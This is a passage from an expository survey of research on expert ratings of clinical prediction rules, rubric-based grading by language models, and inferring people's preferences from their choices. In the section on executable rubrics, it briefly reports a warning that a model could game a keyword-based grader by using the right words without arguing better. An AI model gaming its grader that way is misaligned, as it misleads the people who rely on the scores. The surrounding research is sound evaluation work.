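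One of these rules covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which normally indicate that a patient barely responds to anything. The clinicians rated the risk as high, but the death rate was fairly low because of a coding error. Staff cannot assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube in the usual way, and the database gave all such patients the lowest possible score. The team that maintains the database confirmed this. In a later version of the records, which showed who had a tube, 28% of the 1,236 patients with low scores and no tube died, against 19% of the 6,493 patients with tubes. The clinicians had pictured patients without tubes, but there were about five times as many patients with tubes, so they largely determined the death rate.

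The breathing tube was also a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause that distorted the apparent effect of the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A high ratio is normally a good sign, and clinicians rated it that way, but two of the rules with high ratios had more deaths than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, almost all of whom had no tube, and someone preparing the data had filled each gap with the average, 332.6. One of the rules required a ratio above 336.67, which excluded every patient with a filled-in value, and about 60% of the patients left had tubes. Among patients above that threshold, 13% of those with tubes died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature in both a model of the deaths and a model of the clinicians' ratings. Clinicians used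 it as a sign of how well the lungs worked, but in the model of deaths it largely indicated whether a patient had a tube.

The ratings showed the researchers where to look, but finding the causes took medical knowledge and some investigation. The researchers credit Caruana and his colleague Sarah Tan with pointing out the problem of the missing oxygen values.

In other cases the clinicians may have been wrong. They gave high risk ratings to patients over 80 whose other measurements were reasonably good, but these patients died less often than the ratings implied. They also underestimated the risk from high levels of urea and bilirubin, which earlier research had linked to death. Gennatas and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need further training on such points. But hospitals may admit only the fitter people over 80 to intensive care, which could explain the finding about age. In that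 case, the clinicians could be right about people over 80 in general.

The rules and clinicians' ratings can also disagree because they describe different risks. A clinician might rate how dangerous a condition is before treatment, while the records contain deaths after treatment. Both can then be correct, as with the asthmatic pneumonia patients. Asking clinicians for two ratings, one assuming the usual care and one assuming none, could help detect such cases.

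### Removing and penalising disputed rules

The researchers tested two ways of using the ratings to improve the model. The simpler one, which they call "hard", removes every rule whose disagreement exceeds a limit. They sorted the rules into five groups by the absolute value of ΔRank and removed the most disputed groups one after another.

Removing rules made the model less accurate on held-out patients from the same records. Gennatas and colleagues then tested it on two other datasets. One contained the same patients after the database team had rebuilt many of the values from the raw records, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012. On both, removing the most disputed rules improved the model, but keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made it worse again. The first test shows only that removing disputed rules helped when the coding changed, because many of the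 patients had also been in the training data. The second is more convincing, though all the patients came from one hospital.

The filtered models also needed less data. With only the two groups of rules with the closest agreement, accuracy levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on the newer records. The figure of 400 also includes only the patients needed to fit the weights, and the rules themselves came from thousands of patients.

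The second method, called soft, keeps every rule but makes large weights more costly for disputed ones. It replaces the lasso penalty with:

λ × Σ (1 + γ × |ΔRankₖ| / (SDₖ + 4 × SDₘₐₓ)) × cₖ²

Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and γ sets how much the clinicians' disagreement with the records counts. SDₖ is the spread of the ratings for rule k, and SDₘₐₓ is the largest spread for any rule. With γ = 10, the bracket equals 1 + 10 × 1 / (0.5 + 4), or about 3.2, for rule A in the table. It is 3 for rule B and 1 for rule C. The penalty is slightly lower for B than for A because the clinicians disagreed more among themselves about B, but such disagreement can reduce the extra penalty by at most a fifth. The soft method also improved results on the later data.

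Modellers usually choose γ and λ, or the limit for removing rules, by testing which values work best on held-out data. Gennatas and colleagues found that this fails when those data come from the same source, because they contain the same coding errors and hidden tubes. The values that score best then give the clinicians' ratings no weight. A hospital that wants to benefit from the ratings has to tune the model on records from elsewhere.

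Both methods also treat every large disagreement as a reason to distrust the rule, so they would weaken an accurate rule about urea along with one that depends on a miscoded coma score. The gain on later patients suggests that the clinicians' ratings helped on balance, but a hospital with time to investigate each disputed rule could do better by correcting the data and keeping the sound rules.

### A sound rule can have an odd weight

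The clinicians rated the risk of the patients a rule covers, not the rule's weight in the model, which is the amount it adds to the score once the other rules are accounted for. A rule can even cover high-risk patients and have a negative weight, or the reverse. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, fitted RuleFit to five data sets and found that an average of 7 to 19 rules applied to each held-out case, depending on the data set. In one set, of crab measurements, two rules with nearly the same conditions had weights of −1.23 and +0.17. Each covered 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs were covered by both. A reader who saw only the second rule would think that such measurements raise the score, but for those 36 crabs the two rules together lower it by 1.06.

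Clinicians could therefore agree with every rule's death rate and still miss a set of weights that makes no medical sense. Krishnamoorthy addresses this by allowing each feature to appear in only one tree. The strict form of the method lowers AUC by about 1.8 points on average.

Another solution is to let each rule act alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, built a warning system for intensive care that raises an alert whenever a patient meets all the conditions of any one rule, so a clinician who reviews a rule sees a complete reason for an alert. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, cut them to 389 with the lasso, and kept 180 after clinicians reviewed them.

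The team measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if the system catches most emergencies and most of its alerts are correct. On held-out patients, the score rose from 0.48 for the forest to 0.52 after the lasso and 0.56 after the review. On American records, the final system scored 0.53, against 0.48 for the best version of the forest. The American comparison doesn't separate the clinicians' contribution from the effect of the lasso. Several members of the team work for a company that makes patient monitors.

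### Deciding when a child can breathe without a tube

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method of Gennatas and colleagues to children on ventilators. Doctors must decide when to remove the breathing tube (extubation). If they remove it too early, they may have to put it back, and if they wait too long, they expose the child to lung injury and infection. Every four hours, the model estimated whether the child would be successfully extubated 12 hours later, where success meant that the tube did not have to be put back within 48 hours.

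The researchers used records of 1,436 periods on a ventilator from two children's intensive-care units in the same academic health system. They trained the model on one unit's records and used the other's as an external test. RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists each took about 20 minutes to rate them. Their average ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the observed success rates.

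The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and whose charts did not rule out a breathing test. Counting up from the lowest, the clinicians ranked these children's chances of successful extubation 43rd out of 46. In the training data, none of the cases ended in successful extubation 12 hours later, so the group ranked last. The clinicians may have misread the rule, imagining children whose doctors already considered them ready. But the success rate was 20% in held-out data from the same unit and 40% in the other unit, which suggests that the zero in the training data was unrepresentative.

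Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUC in the other unit from 0.791 to 0.799 and lowered it slightly in the first unit, from 0.817 to 0.814. Digitale and colleagues say that differences this small are unlikely to matter clinically. The 0.799 may also overstate how well the method performs, because this version was the best of seven and the team had no additional data with which to choose among them. The review found no major errors in the records, which the researchers take as a reason to trust the model more.

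That conclusion needs some caution, because agreement between clinicians and records is weak evidence if both contain the same bias. The model counted a case as unsuccessful even if nobody had tried to remove the tube, so, as Digitale and colleagues acknowledge, it mainly predicted when clinicians chose to extubate. The clinicians in the survey worked in the same two units, so their ratings may partly have described their own habits.

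Suppose doctors in these units wait longer than necessary to remove breathing tubes from heavily sedated children. The records will show few successful extubations among them, clinicians will rate their chance of success as low, and ΔRank will be close to zero. The rule will keep its full weight, and the model's output will still favour waiting. Penalising disputed rules cannot correct this kind of error. Ratings from clinicians in hospitals with different habits might expose it, and a trial of earlier extubation would provide stronger evidence.

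### Transplant patients who return to hospital

In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues compared a boosted-tree model with 38 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Both estimated how likely transplant patients were to return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The clinicians, who saw the same information as the model, gave 125 estimates for 83 patients. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The model reached 0.84 on a larger set of held-out patients.

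Dean and colleagues then fitted models to the clinicians' estimates, as Goldberg had done with the psychologists' ratings, and again a weighted sum worked best. Its six features were age, body mass index, a measure of kidney function, average blood sugar on the last day, long-term blood sugar and a history of diabetes. According to SHAP, a post hoc explanation method, the learned model relied more on how much blood sugar had varied, including its highest and lowest values. More than half of the clinicians' responses listed a history of diabetes among the five main factors, but when two clinicians assessed the same patient, their agreement on the main factors was only 0.09, little better than chance.

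The researchers conclude that clinicians overestimate risk compared with the model, but the clinicians' main difficulty seems to have been distinguishing patients who would return to hospital from those who would not. Among patients who stayed out of hospital, 62% of the clinicians' estimates were higher than the model's and 23% were lower. Among those who returned, 67% were lower and 29% were higher. Estimates that barely distinguish the two groups tend to be too high for the first and too low for the second, even if they are right on average. The weighted sum fitted to the clinicians' estimates gave an average risk of 23.0%, the same as the share of all patients who returned.

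Expertise varied too. About two thirds of the participants were endocrinologists, who specialise in hormones and diabetes, and their estimates had an AUC of 0.51. The transplant specialists' estimates had an AUC of 0.65, which rose to 0.88 after they saw the model's predictions.

Dean and colleagues added the weighted sum to the learned model as a feature, which raised the AUC from 0.840 to 0.864. They attribute the gain to human intuition that complements the algorithm. But the weighted sum uses only features the model already had, so it cannot contain anything a clinician noticed at the bedside. It may have helped by combining those features in a useful way that could have been hard to learn from only about 1,150 patients.

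## Written grading criteria that change as people apply them

The intensive-care clinicians rated rules that a program had extracted from patient records. Many organisations now do the reverse, with people writing the criteria and a program applying them. A company that uses a language model (a program that writes text in response to instructions) may produce thousands of outputs a day, too many for its staff to read. The staff can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the answer contains no personal information", and have a second language model grade each output against it. This second model also makes mistakes, and small changes to the wording of its instructions can change its grades, so somebody has to check it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a program that helps people check the grading model.

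### From a criterion to a check

EvalGen first gives GPT-4 the prompt, which is the company's instructions to the first model, and GPT-4 proposes pass-or-fail criteria for the outputs in plain English. The person edits, deletes or adds criteria and chooses how to test each one. For example, a short Python program can count words, while a judging model is better suited to assessing tone. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs.

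Meanwhile, the person grades sample outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that are probably bad and ones that are probably good, so that the sample contains both. It rescores the candidate checks after every grade and keeps the best one for each criterion. At the end, a report card shows how well the chosen checks match the person's grades.

The match depends on the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. EvalGen combines the two:

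alignment = 2 × caught × (1 − wrongly failed) / (caught + 1 − wrongly failed)

Suppose a model extracts names from tweets, and a person grades ten of its outputs, marking five good and five bad. Three of the bad outputs list a common noun such as "breakfast", and the other two contain hashtags. A judging model then checks whether every item is a proper noun. It fails the three outputs with common nouns, but also fails a good one because it misclassifies the company Apple as a fruit. The check therefore catches 60% of the bad outputs and passes 80% of the good ones. Its alignment is the harmonic mean of these two rates, 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 1.4, or 69%. A check that failed everything would catch every bad output but have an alignment of zero, because it would pass no good ones.

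The check found every common noun but caught only 60% of the bad outputs, because a thumbs-down does not show which criterion an output broke. Adding a hashtag check would raise that to 100%, since an output fails the set if it fails any check. Three people who tried EvalGen found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind when giving a single grade and wanted to grade each criterion separately.

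Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a program that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On notes extracted from 84 medical conversations, each program caught only a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded all the outputs, so other users might get worse results.

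### Nine developers revise their criteria

Nine people who build products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers gave them a model that extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each person or thing in a sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. Participants were less sure that the finished checks matched their grades, giving answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Participants needed criteria in order to grade, but grading led them to change those criteria, a pattern the researchers call criteria drift.

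Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and began to wonder whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable if the model dropped the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

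Two people could also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine had a rule against hashtags, and two of them received the same Python check, which looked for the # character. One was happy for the model to list Nike without the symbol, so the check matched that person's grades. The other did not want Nike listed at all, and the check could not detect it without the symbol. Further grading would not have helped, because every candidate check misread the rule in the same way.

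The participants were experienced developers working briefly on somebody else's task, so the study shows that drift occurs but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift. They compare the developers to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors, and to judges who keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive.

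### Testing a rule that the evidence has changed

Goldberg could compare psychologists' ratings with hospital diagnoses, and the intensive-care researchers could compare clinicians' ratings with deaths. The wording of a rule did not change those outcomes. EvalGen can be tested only against a person's grades, which depend on how that person understands the criterion while grading.

Suppose the person grading the ten tweets also decides that most items, rather than all, must be proper nouns. She goes back and changes two of her grades from bad to good, because those outputs contained only one common noun each. The check itself has not changed, but its scores have:

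| | Original grades | Revised grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad outputs caught | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Alignment | 69% | 42% |

If she had not revised the two grades, the report card would still have shown 69%, a good match with a criterion she no longer held. This can easily happen. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

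Shankar and colleagues suggest asking users to reassess outputs after they change a criterion. This makes the grades consistent, but it is not an independent test, because users revised the wording to fit those same outputs. For an independent test, they should leave the wording unchanged, grade a new batch of outputs and compare the checks with the new grades. If that batch leads them to revise the criterion again, it is no longer held-out data, and they need another. Changing the prompt or the model may also produce new kinds of output, so users may have to repeat the process.

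### Discovering a preference or fitting the examples

A person who revises a criterion may have needed an example to realise what she wanted all along. She may also have overfitted the criterion to accidental features of the outputs she saw. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that one common noun did no harm. Or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, in which case its pass rate would rise without its outputs improving.

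In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services wrote criteria for three prompts in their field. They wrote an initial set after reading only the prompt, then revised it after seeing three outputs. Five language models did the same.

The experts drew on professional knowledge, especially before they saw any outputs. One dietitian wanted the model to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay people cared more about clear layout and plain language, while the language models mostly restated the prompt. After seeing the outputs, experts added criteria in response to errors and lay people in response to gaps, but the models did neither. The criteria from all three sources also converged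 on features present in the outputs. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by models alone could overfit flawed outputs.

People may also overfit their criteria to the outputs they see. If a dietitian spots dangerous advice and writes a criterion against it, she is applying knowledge she already had, so the criterion is probably a discovery. If she starts to require a table because all three outputs contained one, she is more likely to be overfitting. The convergence fits either explanation, because everyone working on a prompt saw the same three outputs.

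A better test would show two groups different outputs for the same prompt. If both groups arrived at similar criteria, that would suggest they had discovered those criteria. Different criteria would be harder to interpret, because each set of outputs might have exposed different faults. In that case, the groups could swap outputs and see which criteria they still wanted.

### Criteria inferred from reviewers' comments

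Some researchers infer people's criteria from past behaviour, such as choices or written feedback, instead of asking for them. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses the comments that reviewers leave beside passages of a document. A language model drafts a rubric from a set of these comments. For each criterion, the rubric gives examples and states when the criterion applies, what concern to raise and where it stops applying. A model then uses the rubric to predict the reviewer's comment on a passage and lists the criteria it used. A judging model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment, and another step revises the criteria that led to poor predictions.

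After ten rounds of revision, the researchers picked the version of the rubric that did best on a validation set and tested it on new documents. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the revised one. It was 3.97 when the model was given three similar past comments instead of a rubric.

Only two of the nine tasks, reviews of research proposals and of essays, used real comments. The revised rubric raised the average by about 0.6 points on those two and by about 2.4 points on the other seven. But a language model had generated the comments for those seven from an existing rubric, so there was certain to be a rubric to recover. The main experiments also used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict the comments and to judge the predictions. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check its scores against human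 judgements.

For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The additions covered unclear wording, misplaced content, literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and what the reviewer praised. A reviewer could read this list and judge whether it matches their own criteria. Predicting the reviewer's comments is a fair test of the rubric because the reviewer wrote them without seeing it. However, the researchers told the model which passages had comments, so the test does not show whether the model could use the rubric to identify passages that a reviewer would not comment on.

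### Judging models disagree about the same words

Even if a person settles on a wording, the judging model still decides what it means. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, gave three judging models the same 14 criteria for a good argument, such as clarity and credibility. They used 94 pairs of arguments and counted how often each model gave the better argument the higher total score:

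| Judging model | Yes or no for each criterion | 1 to 10 for each criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 71% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from ties, which count as errors. Qwen3-14B had 17 ties with yes-or-no answers and one with scores from 1 to 10. But ties cannot explain the range from 71% to 90% in the last column, where no model had more than three ties. Even with identical criteria, the result depended heavily on which model did the judging.

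The researchers' solution is to have a language model translate each criterion into a Python program once, then run the programs on every response. The same response always gets the same score, and some of the programs run more than a hundred times faster than the judging model. The best of nine sets of programs chose the better argument 91% of the time. Qwen3-30B with yes-or-no answers, the main comparison, did so 76% of the time, but Qwen3-14B with scores from 1 to 10 did about as well as the programs. On health questions, the best programs chose the better response 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

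The programs are intrinsically interpretable. One of them, written by GPT-5.5, scores cogency, which is roughly whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. It gives an argument one point for having at least 40 words, two for words that suggest a conclusion, such as "therefore" or "should", and up to four for words such as "because" and "since". Because it also matches "so" inside other words, any argument that contains "person" gets credit for having a conclusion.

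The program meant to grade cogency mostly checks vocabulary. Someone can see this mismatch by reading the code, but couldn't see it from a judging model's yes or no. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to include the right words without arguing any better. They did not test whether people can inspect the programs. One developer in the EvalGen study was willing to read about ten lines of code but would probably judge a longer function by its results, and the cogency program is far longer than ten lines.

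### What expert agreement can establish

Another way to check a written criterion is to ask a second expert about it. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, together with 19,356 criteria for grading a language model's responses, each weighted from −10 to 10. Experts who had not written the task then judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

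This is good evidence that the criteria contain few obvious mistakes, but experts who accept a criterion may still apply it differently. When two experts graded the same responses on 101 tasks, their agreement beyond chance was 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement. If half the verdicts were "yes", this would mean the experts agreed on about 79% of them. Two of the three judging models that Akyürek and colleagues tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A company could therefore replace an expert grader with either of those two models without losing much consistency, but graders can apply a criterion consistently even when it is a poor one.

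One task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without being forced to sell assets. A response earns ten points for giving at least three numerical warning signs. Another expert's approval of this criterion would not show that banks that monitor three warning signs survive shocks more often than banks that monitor two. The doctors who rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease were also experts, and their ratings failed to predict survival. To learn whether the benchmark's criteria identify good advice, researchers would have to compare the scores with outcomes for people who followed the advice, such as whether the bank avoided a forced sale or a court accepted the filing.

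## Preferences inferred from choices and shown for correction

People can't always put their criteria into words, and the developers who tested EvalGen kept revising theirs as they graded. Researchers can instead infer criteria from choices, as Morris and colleagues did when they fitted weights to nine attributes of homes and films. They started with a list of attributes, but most real options don't come with one. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method in which a language model writes the list. A statistical model then estimates how much each item matters to a person, and the person can correct its inferences.

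### What one choice reveals

Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she liked the small classes or the focus on the liberal arts, and nobody would guess that she chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. A statistical model treats every difference between the two universities as an equally plausible reason unless its designers build in some common sense.

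The standard tool for inferring preferences from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after an article of 1952. It gives each option a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

In the usual version, the score is a weighted sum of the option's features. Suppose one film is rated 2 points higher than another for humour and 1 point lower for suspense, and a viewer's weights are 0.5 for humour and 0.3 for suspense. The first film's score is then higher by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, which gives a 67% chance that she chooses it.

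A researcher has to infer the weights from the choice. A difference of 0.7 could also come from a viewer who gives humour a weight of 0.35 and ignores suspense, or from one who ignores humour and dislikes suspense, with a weight of −0.7. With two features, the researcher could distinguish these viewers after a few more choices. But Wojtowicz and colleagues represent each option by an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that a program computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Twenty choices cannot determine 4,096 weights, and nobody could interpret those weights anyway, because the numbers in an embedding aren't labelled with features such as humour.

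The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one score per option can account for all the choices. A score difference of 0.7 means odds of about two to one. If people choose A over B by two to one and B over C by two to one, the differences add up to 1.4, which means they should choose A over C by about four to one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that when real choices break this pattern, fitting the model yields the closest approximation it allows, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the options equal scores. If the data rarely include the pair C and A, A gets the highest score and C the lowest. The inferred preferences therefore depend partly on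 how often the researchers showed each pair.

### Five stages from options to named dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues reduce the 4,096 numbers to a short list of named dimensions. First, a program samples 100 pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones. Then the language model Qwen3-32B gives five reasons why someone might choose each option, for 1,000 reasons in all. The researchers instruct it to give general tastes, such as a liking for slow-building tension, and not remarks that apply only to one film.

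The model then merges the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. For films, the dimensions include action intensity, emotional depth and family-friendly content. For moral dilemmas, they include privacy, social harmony and moral integrity.

In the fourth stage, the language model compares options two at a time on each dimension, for example by judging which of two films is more suspenseful. It judges every pair in both orders, and the program discards verdicts that change with the order. A Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into scores, which in this example measure how suspenseful each film is, not whether anyone likes it.

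The last stage links the scores to the embeddings. For each dimension, the program looks for a direction in the embedding space, meaning a set of 4,096 weights that roughly reproduces the options' scores when applied to their embeddings. It can then describe the difference between any two films with ten numbers, and it needs to estimate only ten weights per person.

The meaning of each name depends on how Qwen3-32B applied it when scoring the options. Participants in the experiments therefore began with five practice questions, such as which of two films has more emotional depth, and learned immediately whether their answers matched the model's scores.

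### How corrections enter the estimate

After each choice, the screen shows three dimensions on which the two options differ strongly, with a statement of the viewer's preference on each. For example, if the chosen film has much more action than the other, the statement is that the viewer loves action intensity. Some participants could affirm or remove each statement, and others could change it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

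Each statement interprets a single choice without considering earlier ones. Participants see the weights the model inferred from all their choices only in a summary at the end.

The program uses the corrections as a prior, an initial estimate that the choices can then shift. For each dimension, it averages the values of the statements shown, counting a removed statement as zero. Suppose statements about action appear after four choices, with values of 2, 1, 2 and −1, and the participant affirms the first two and removes the others. Her prior for action is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The program rescales the priors to match the size of the weights it would infer from the choices alone. It then looks for the weights θ that minimise:

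error in predicting the choices + (λ/2) × Σ θₖ² + (μ/2) × Σ (θₖ − priorₖ)²

The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards the participant's corrections. The corrections have no effect when μ is zero, and the choices have almost none when μ is very large.

A removed statement counts as zero, which pulls the weight towards indifference even if the participant meant something else. Someone who loves action but chose an action film for its jokes might remove the statement about action because it misstates her reason, and the model would then underestimate how much she likes action. If someone who hates action chose the same film and removed the statement, the model would still overestimate how much she likes action, because only the five levels let her record a dislike.

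### Gains from the dimensions and from the corrections

Wojtowicz and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before running two online experiments. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in an everyday moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. A third of the participants saw no statements, a third could affirm or remove statements, and a third could choose among the five levels.

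The researchers fitted weights to 19 of a participant's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each choice. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to accuracy. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Films, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named dimensions against random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 | +7.3 | +4.6 |
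| Affirm or remove, against named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7* | +1.8 | +0.1* |
| Five levels, against named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 | +1.1* | +0.5* |

The named dimensions brought the largest gain, about 1.6 more correct predictions in 20 for dilemmas. But random directions are a weak comparison, because ten of them capture on average only about 0.2% of the variation between embeddings. The researchers also tried principal components analysis, which finds the ten directions along which the options vary most but doesn't name them. The named dimensions predicted dilemma choices better than these directions did. They predicted film choices about equally well, so the gain over random directions for films does not depend on the dimensions having names. Naming the dimensions made the weights readable without loss of accuracy.

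The corrections added less, and the amount depended on the settings. For the tuned results, the researchers chose μ and related settings using other participants' data. Under the live settings, which the program used during the experiment, only one of the four gains from corrections was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the live settings pulled the weights too strongly towards the corrections. They recommend a pilot with about 50 people before anyone uses the method for a new kind of choice. The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated.

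Participants saw the statements while they were still making choices, which may have inflated the gain. Someone who has just affirmed that she values tradition may pick the traditional action next time to be consistent. A second session without the statements would show whether the corrections still predict participants' choices.

At the end, participants compared a summary of their preferences that used their corrections with one that did not. On a six-point scale, those who had judged dilemmas favoured the corrected summary by an average of 0.47 points after affirming or removing statements and 0.64 after using the five levels. For films, the averages were 1.07 and 1.37.

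Yet the film summaries used the live settings, under which the corrections barely improved prediction. People clearly preferred a description of themselves that predicted their choices no better than the alternative, perhaps because they recognised their own corrections in it. A participant's approval is therefore poor evidence that the summary contains the criteria she applies. Her approval may still matter, because someone who wants to watch fewer action films could reject an accurate inference about her habits. A service that recommends films would then have to decide whether to follow her choices or her correction.

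### What the dimensions leave out

The ten dimensions capture about 15% of the variation between the options' embeddings for both dilemmas and films. Fifteen dimensions capture 17% for wines and 6% for language model responses. Ten unnamed directions could capture at most about 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films.

These percentages measure how much of the variation in the embedding the dimensions account for, not how much of people's choices they explain. An embedding reflects many differences that nobody cares about, such as the names of characters in a plot summary, so a low percentage can be harmless. A dimension that accounts for little of the variation can still determine one person's choice. Family-friendly content accounts for 1.3% of the variation between films, but a parent choosing for a six-year-old may consider nothing else.

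Omissions are harder to correct than wrong inferences. The text used to create each film's embedding named the director and the leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions concerns either. A viewer who chose a film for its star would see three statements about matters such as suspense or humour, and could remove all three but not add one about the star. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the dimensions may inherit biases from the language model that proposed them, and they did not check the lists against an independent one. Their tests with people covered only dilemmas and films.

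### Principles and features behind annotators' votes

Companies that train language models ask annotators to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The companies collect large numbers of these votes and train their models to produce responses like the winners, often without knowing which qualities the annotators favor.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses such votes into a short list of written principles. For each vote, a language model proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the votes, and the program discards principles that don't help reproduce the votes or that apply to fewer than 10% of them.

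Findeis and colleagues tested the final list by giving it to a language model and asking the model to vote on new pairs. This test is weak on ordinary votes, because language models already agree with most annotators without any list. So the researchers also reversed every vote, extracted principles from 324 of the reversed votes, and tested them on another 324. GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed votes with the principles and 34% without them.

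The principles clearly contained information about the votes, though not all of it, since simply reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have matched about 66% of them. In a smaller version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing with the same principles, so here too the result depended on which model applied the criteria. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that the compression loses information and that different lists can explain the same votes.

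*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with the responses instead of the votes. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference between two responses' embeddings using about four of 32 learned features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if another language model can use it to tell which responses have the feature. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

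Votes can reveal a preference about a feature only if the two responses differ on that feature in at least some pairs. If both responses are always formal, for example, the votes contain no evidence about informality. Because the features come from the responses alone, researchers can find this gap before paying anyone to vote.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a larger, uninterpretable model. Some annotators had also written explanations of their votes, which the method did not use. A judging model matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is some evidence that the features correspond to annotators' stated reasons as well as their votes.

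A feature that predicts votes may not be the reason for them. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant material. Someone who saw only the figure could conclude that the annotators were hostile to environmental concerns, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid sustainability when a user asks about it.

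In votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing language models, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often harmful, and the winning response often complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the result. The reversal raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and did not reduce its performance on other tests. Here developers overruled the voters, whereas the participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments corrected inferences only about themselves.

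Some differences between annotators are less troubling. Most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They adjusted the weight of this feature for each annotator and left the others fixed, which improved predictions slightly. A company could adapt a model's formatting to each user in this way without changing the political views it expresses.

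### When the criteria do not simply add up

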